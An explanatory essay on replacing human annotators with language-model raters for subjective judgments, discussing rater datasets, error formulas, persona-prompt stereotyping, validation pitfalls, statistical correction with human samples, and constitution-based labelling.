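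In Pluralis, Krippendorff's alpha was above 0.91 in Bangladesh and Singapore but between 0.35 and 0.65 in India, Pakistan and Taiwan. This doesn't show that Bangladeshis agree with one another more than Indians do, because the Bangladeshi raters were three volunteers who had trained together, and the teams settled labels differently. Pluralis is better evidence that chatbots miss local taboos than of how many people in each country hold them.

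### The Moral Machine

A public website can reach far more communities than paid recruitment, if the developer accepts participants who select themselves. The Moral Machine, a website launched by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2016, showed visitors a self-driving car with failed brakes and asked which of two groups it should spare. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad et al., 2018) reports results from about 40 million decisions collected in 233 countries and territories. The site varied the potential victims at random, so the researchers could estimate how much each feature, such as age or number of people, changed the average choice. Visitors generally preferred to spare humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old, although this last preference was weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries.

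With 40 million answers, random error is tiny, but the error from self-selection doesn't shrink as the sample grows. The visitors were disproportionately young, male and college-educated. They also couldn't say that the car should ignore age or gender, and when Bigman and Gray offered that option in a 2020 study, most people took it.

The main datasets make very different trades between breadth and depth.

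| Dataset | Cases | Raters | Communities | What each rater gives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moral Machine | Randomly generated dilemmas | Millions in total | 233 countries and territories, self-selected | A choice between two outcomes |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 comparisons | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts | 5 countries | A choice among four answers |
| Toxicity | 107,620 comments | 5 per comment | United States | A severity rating |
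| Pluralis v0.1 | 6,448 prompts | 3 per rated reply | 6 places in Asia | Two verdicts, with category and severity |
| D3 | 4,554 comments | 4,309 in total | 21 countries | An offensiveness rating |
| CoVal | 986 prompts | About 1,000 in total | 19 countries | A ranking and rated criteria |
| DICES | 350 conversations | 104 per conversation | United States, by quota | Answers to 16 questions |
| PluriHarms | 150 prompts | 100 per prompt | United States, convenience pool | A 0–100 rating and long questionnaires |

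### Four ways to use a model rater

A model rater seems to avoid these trades, because it can label every case for every community. Developers use such models in four main ways:

- The model applies a written definition, policy or constitution to each case.
- The model imitates a group, following a prompt such as "answer as a Black woman would".
- The model learns from a small sample of human labels, through training or through examples in the prompt.
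- The model labels everything, people label a sample, and a statistical formula uses the sample to correct the model's results.

### The case for model raters

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) write in *When Synthetic Users Fail* that a survey that takes months and thousands of dollars can be approximated in minutes for the price of a few model calls. A developer can also use a model to relabel a whole dataset whenever the definition of the concept changes.

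Model raters are fairly consistent, too. Parrish and colleagues had a model check the quality of 932 chatbot replies three times. Its three verdicts matched for 96% of replies on grammar and 88.5% on factual accuracy.

Model raters can also spare people from reading abuse. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) argues that this benefit may sometimes outweigh the harm of representing groups imperfectly. Employers can also reduce the harm to human raters. For example, one of the firms that supplied raters for Pluralis limits screen time, rotates tasks and employs counsellors. But someone still has to read the material, and the best-informed raters are often the people it targets.

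The most ambitious argument is that models can be more accurate than a few people. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 120 online comments. At least 50 members of a gender group had said whether they personally found each comment toxic. Models and other people then estimated what percentage of that group would say so. A single model estimate was more accurate than a single person's estimate for every group, even when that person belonged to the group. People tended to underestimate this percentage. For women's opinions, one model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own labels.

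Amin and colleagues explain this with a formula for the expected squared error of an average of k estimates:

error = b² + cV + (1 − c)V/k

Here b is the average bias, V is the variance of a single estimate, and c is the correlation between the errors. Randomly chosen members of a group who report their own opinions have no bias and uncorrelated errors, so their error is V/k, which is large when k is small. A model has some bias but little variance. Asking the model again hardly helps, because repeated answers shrink only the last term.

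The formula also shows that matching three to five people can be a low bar. In a group that splits 60 to 40, V is 0.24, so an average of three to five labels is typically off by 22 to 28 percentage points. A model with a steady bias of ten points would be as accurate as an average of 24 people's labels, and one with a bias of five points would match 96. A model rater can sensibly replace a tiny crowd, but a tiny crowd is itself too inaccurate for developers who want to know how a community divides on a disputed case.

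Amin and colleagues expect models to do worse on rare or very specific groups, which developers have the most trouble recruiting. They also found that letting a model reason before answering could make its estimates worse. They attribute this to the model shifting from predicting people's reactions to checking the comment against a general standard.

### When models imitate groups

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared ratings from 23 open-weight models with human ratings of texts for politeness, intimacy and offensiveness. Without a demographic prompt, the models' ratings came closest to those of White and college-educated raters.

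The researchers then told each model which group to represent. The table covers offensiveness, on a scale from 0 to 1, for instruction-tuned models, the kind developers use in chatbots. If a model imitated a group faithfully, the numbers in each row would match.

| Group | Group's actual difference from the average rater | Change in the models' ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
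| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |

The models' ratings overstated a real difference for Black raters and showed a difference for women that did not exist. The prompts moved the models' ratings further from those of Black raters, Asian raters and women, and the effect was worst for Black women. In base models, which have not had instruction tuning, the prompts brought the ratings closer to those of every group, so the researchers suspect that instruction tuning causes the problem.

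Each text had only about six human ratings, so the pattern across thousands of texts is more convincing than any single comparison between people and models. The largest model had 70 billion parameters. Stronger models might do better, but size made no difference to how well the tested models responded to the prompts.

Chen and colleagues found a similar exaggeration when two Claude models and two Llama models simulated survey answers. Political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' actual confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the simulated answers. The larger models stereotyped at least as much as the smallest one. None of the four models predicted individuals' answers better than the strongest simple statistical baseline. On questions from the World Values Survey, they were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than a baseline built from demographics.

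For example, suppose 60% of people who keep the fast and 20% of an equally large group of other people call the joke harmful. Group membership then explains 17% of the variation in their answers. If a model changes those shares to 95% and 10%, membership explains 72%. This flattening removes most of the disagreement within the groups and makes them look further apart.

Flattening also occurs in free text. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared four 2023 models with 3,200 people. When asked to answer a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 dwelt on not being able to see the crowds at the border. Its answers in that role were more like sighted people's imitations of people with impaired vision than like what people with impaired vision wrote. *The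 Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) found this sameness especially in simulated members of marginalised gender and racial groups.

Wang and colleagues, however, found no such misportrayal in labelling tasks such as toxicity, where identity made little difference to the answers. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* also found no consistent or substantial bias against any demographic group. Disagreement among the raters was the best predictor of a model disagreeing with a rater. This is partly arithmetic, since a single label can match at most 60% of raters who split 60 to 40, but it still means that model labels are least representative on contested cases, whichever groups are involved.

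### Passing the test by siding with the majority

Developers usually validate a model rater by checking that it agrees with people. *AltRA-Test* (2026) shows in a simulation that this check can favor models that ignore a minority view. The simulation had ten raters, divided between a larger and a smaller group, and tested whether a model could replace a rater without reducing agreement in the pool. A model that ignored the smaller group often passed, even when its ratings were somewhat noisier than people's. A model that matched the smaller group's ratings rarely passed when the larger group dominated. A developer could therefore run the test correctly and still choose a model that ignores the smaller group's views.

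Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, make a broader criticism of validating model raters by their agreement with people. In Jacobs and Wallach's terms, such agreement is evidence of convergent validity, and it is worth little if the human labels don't measure the right thing. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at studies that had tested models against the same human ratings of news summaries. The original raters judged "fluency" on a five-point scale, using a written definition. One later study gave its model a different definition and a three-point scale, and another gave no definition. A high correlation between such scores doesn't show that the people and the model were judging the same thing. The paper also cites evidence that models often follow their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the instructions, and mix up criteria such as fluency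 and relevance.

Much of this critique also applies to human raters. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, people given only a short definition apparently fell back on their own views. The critique therefore supports careful definitions more than it supports choosing people over models. Still, interpretations at least vary across a crowd, while a single model applies the same one to the whole dataset.

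Model raters can make many errors even when given a detailed definition. To apply the Pluralis standards automatically, Parrish and colleagues combined several models into one judge, gave them written categories and 70 worked examples, and revised the instructions wherever the models disagreed with people. On the chatbots that broke the safety rules least often, the judge missed 61% to 68% of the violations people had found. When violations are rare, overall accuracy can be high despite such failures, as can raw agreement between raters. Some of the apparent misses may reflect the quirks of three raters, but Parrish and colleagues treat the judge as a tool for sorting cases, not a replacement for local people.

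### Correcting the model with human labels

A small human sample can correct much of a model's error when a developer needs a group's average rating rather than a verdict on each case. Suppose a model rates 10,000 replies and labels 30% of them harmful. People who keep the fast then rate a random 200 of those replies, one person per reply, and label 45% harmful. The model labeled 32% of the same 200 harmful, which is 13 points too low. Adding 13 points to the model's 30% gives a corrected estimate of 43% for all 10,000.

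Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, apply this correction to each demographic group separately. They also predict where the model will err most, collect more human labels there, and reweight the results to account for the uneven sampling. They tested the method on offensiveness ratings from three age groups. They looked for coverage of at least 90%, where coverage is how often the confidence interval contains the group's true average.

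| Method | Coverage | Average error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2, no examples | 11.7% | Over 19 points |
| GPT-5.2, told the rater's demographics | 13.3% | Over 19 points |
| GPT-5.2, with a few human examples | 53.3% | 14.2 points |
| Corrected, random human sample | 95% | 3.9 points |
| Corrected, targeted human sample | 95% | 6.0 points |

Correction made a large difference. Targeting had a smaller effect, slightly reducing the error for people over 50, the hardest group to predict, but increasing the average error. On politeness, where GPT-5.2 was already more accurate, correction reduced the average error by at most about a point.

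The correction also saves the least money on contested cases. In the example of the 10,000 replies, suppose the model and the raters disagreed on a quarter of the 200 human-labeled replies. The standard error of the corrected estimate would be 3.4 points, barely below the 3.5 from the human labels alone. If they disagreed on only 13%, the standard error would fall to 2.4 points. The method can't identify which of the other 9,800 replies people would object to, so it suits an audit better than a filter or a training set.

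### When the developer writes the definition

A developer can also replace human raters with a model that applies guidelines the developer wrote. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its general-access Claude models. Claude uses it to produce training data, including rankings of possible answers like those human raters produce in preference comparisons. Most of the constitution explains why Claude should behave in certain ways, and it sets firm rules only for some especially high-stakes cases.

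This is the prescriptive approach with a model in place of the crowd, and consistency should rise for the same reason that detailed guidelines raised agreement among people. Anyone can also read the constitution and object to a sentence in it, which was not possible with the private definitions of "harmless" that Anthropic's raters used in 2022.

A developer who switches to model raters loses the human raters' power to disagree. Four people out of ten could call the joke harmful, whatever the developer thought of it. If a constitution's authors write that teasing people about a religious custom is harmless, nearly all the model's labels will agree with them, and the data won't show any objection. Crowds never had full authority, since developers chose the cases, the wording and the voting rule, but they could still give answers the developer didn't expect.

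Only part of the authority that the raters lose passes to the people who write the constitution. When a constitution relies on reasons more than rules, the model has to interpret what those reasons imply for an office dinner, and its interpretation depends on everything else it learned in training. Two models could apply the same constitution and rank the jokes differently.

A developer can still collect human labels on a sample and compare them with the constitution's, as OpenAI did when it checked its Model Spec against people's rankings. The calculation is the same as in the statistical correction, but Mehrotra and colleagues count a gap between people and the model as the model's error, while a developer who treats the constitution as the standard would count it as the raters' error. That developer would see no reason to change anything because of a 13-point difference among people who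 keep the fast.
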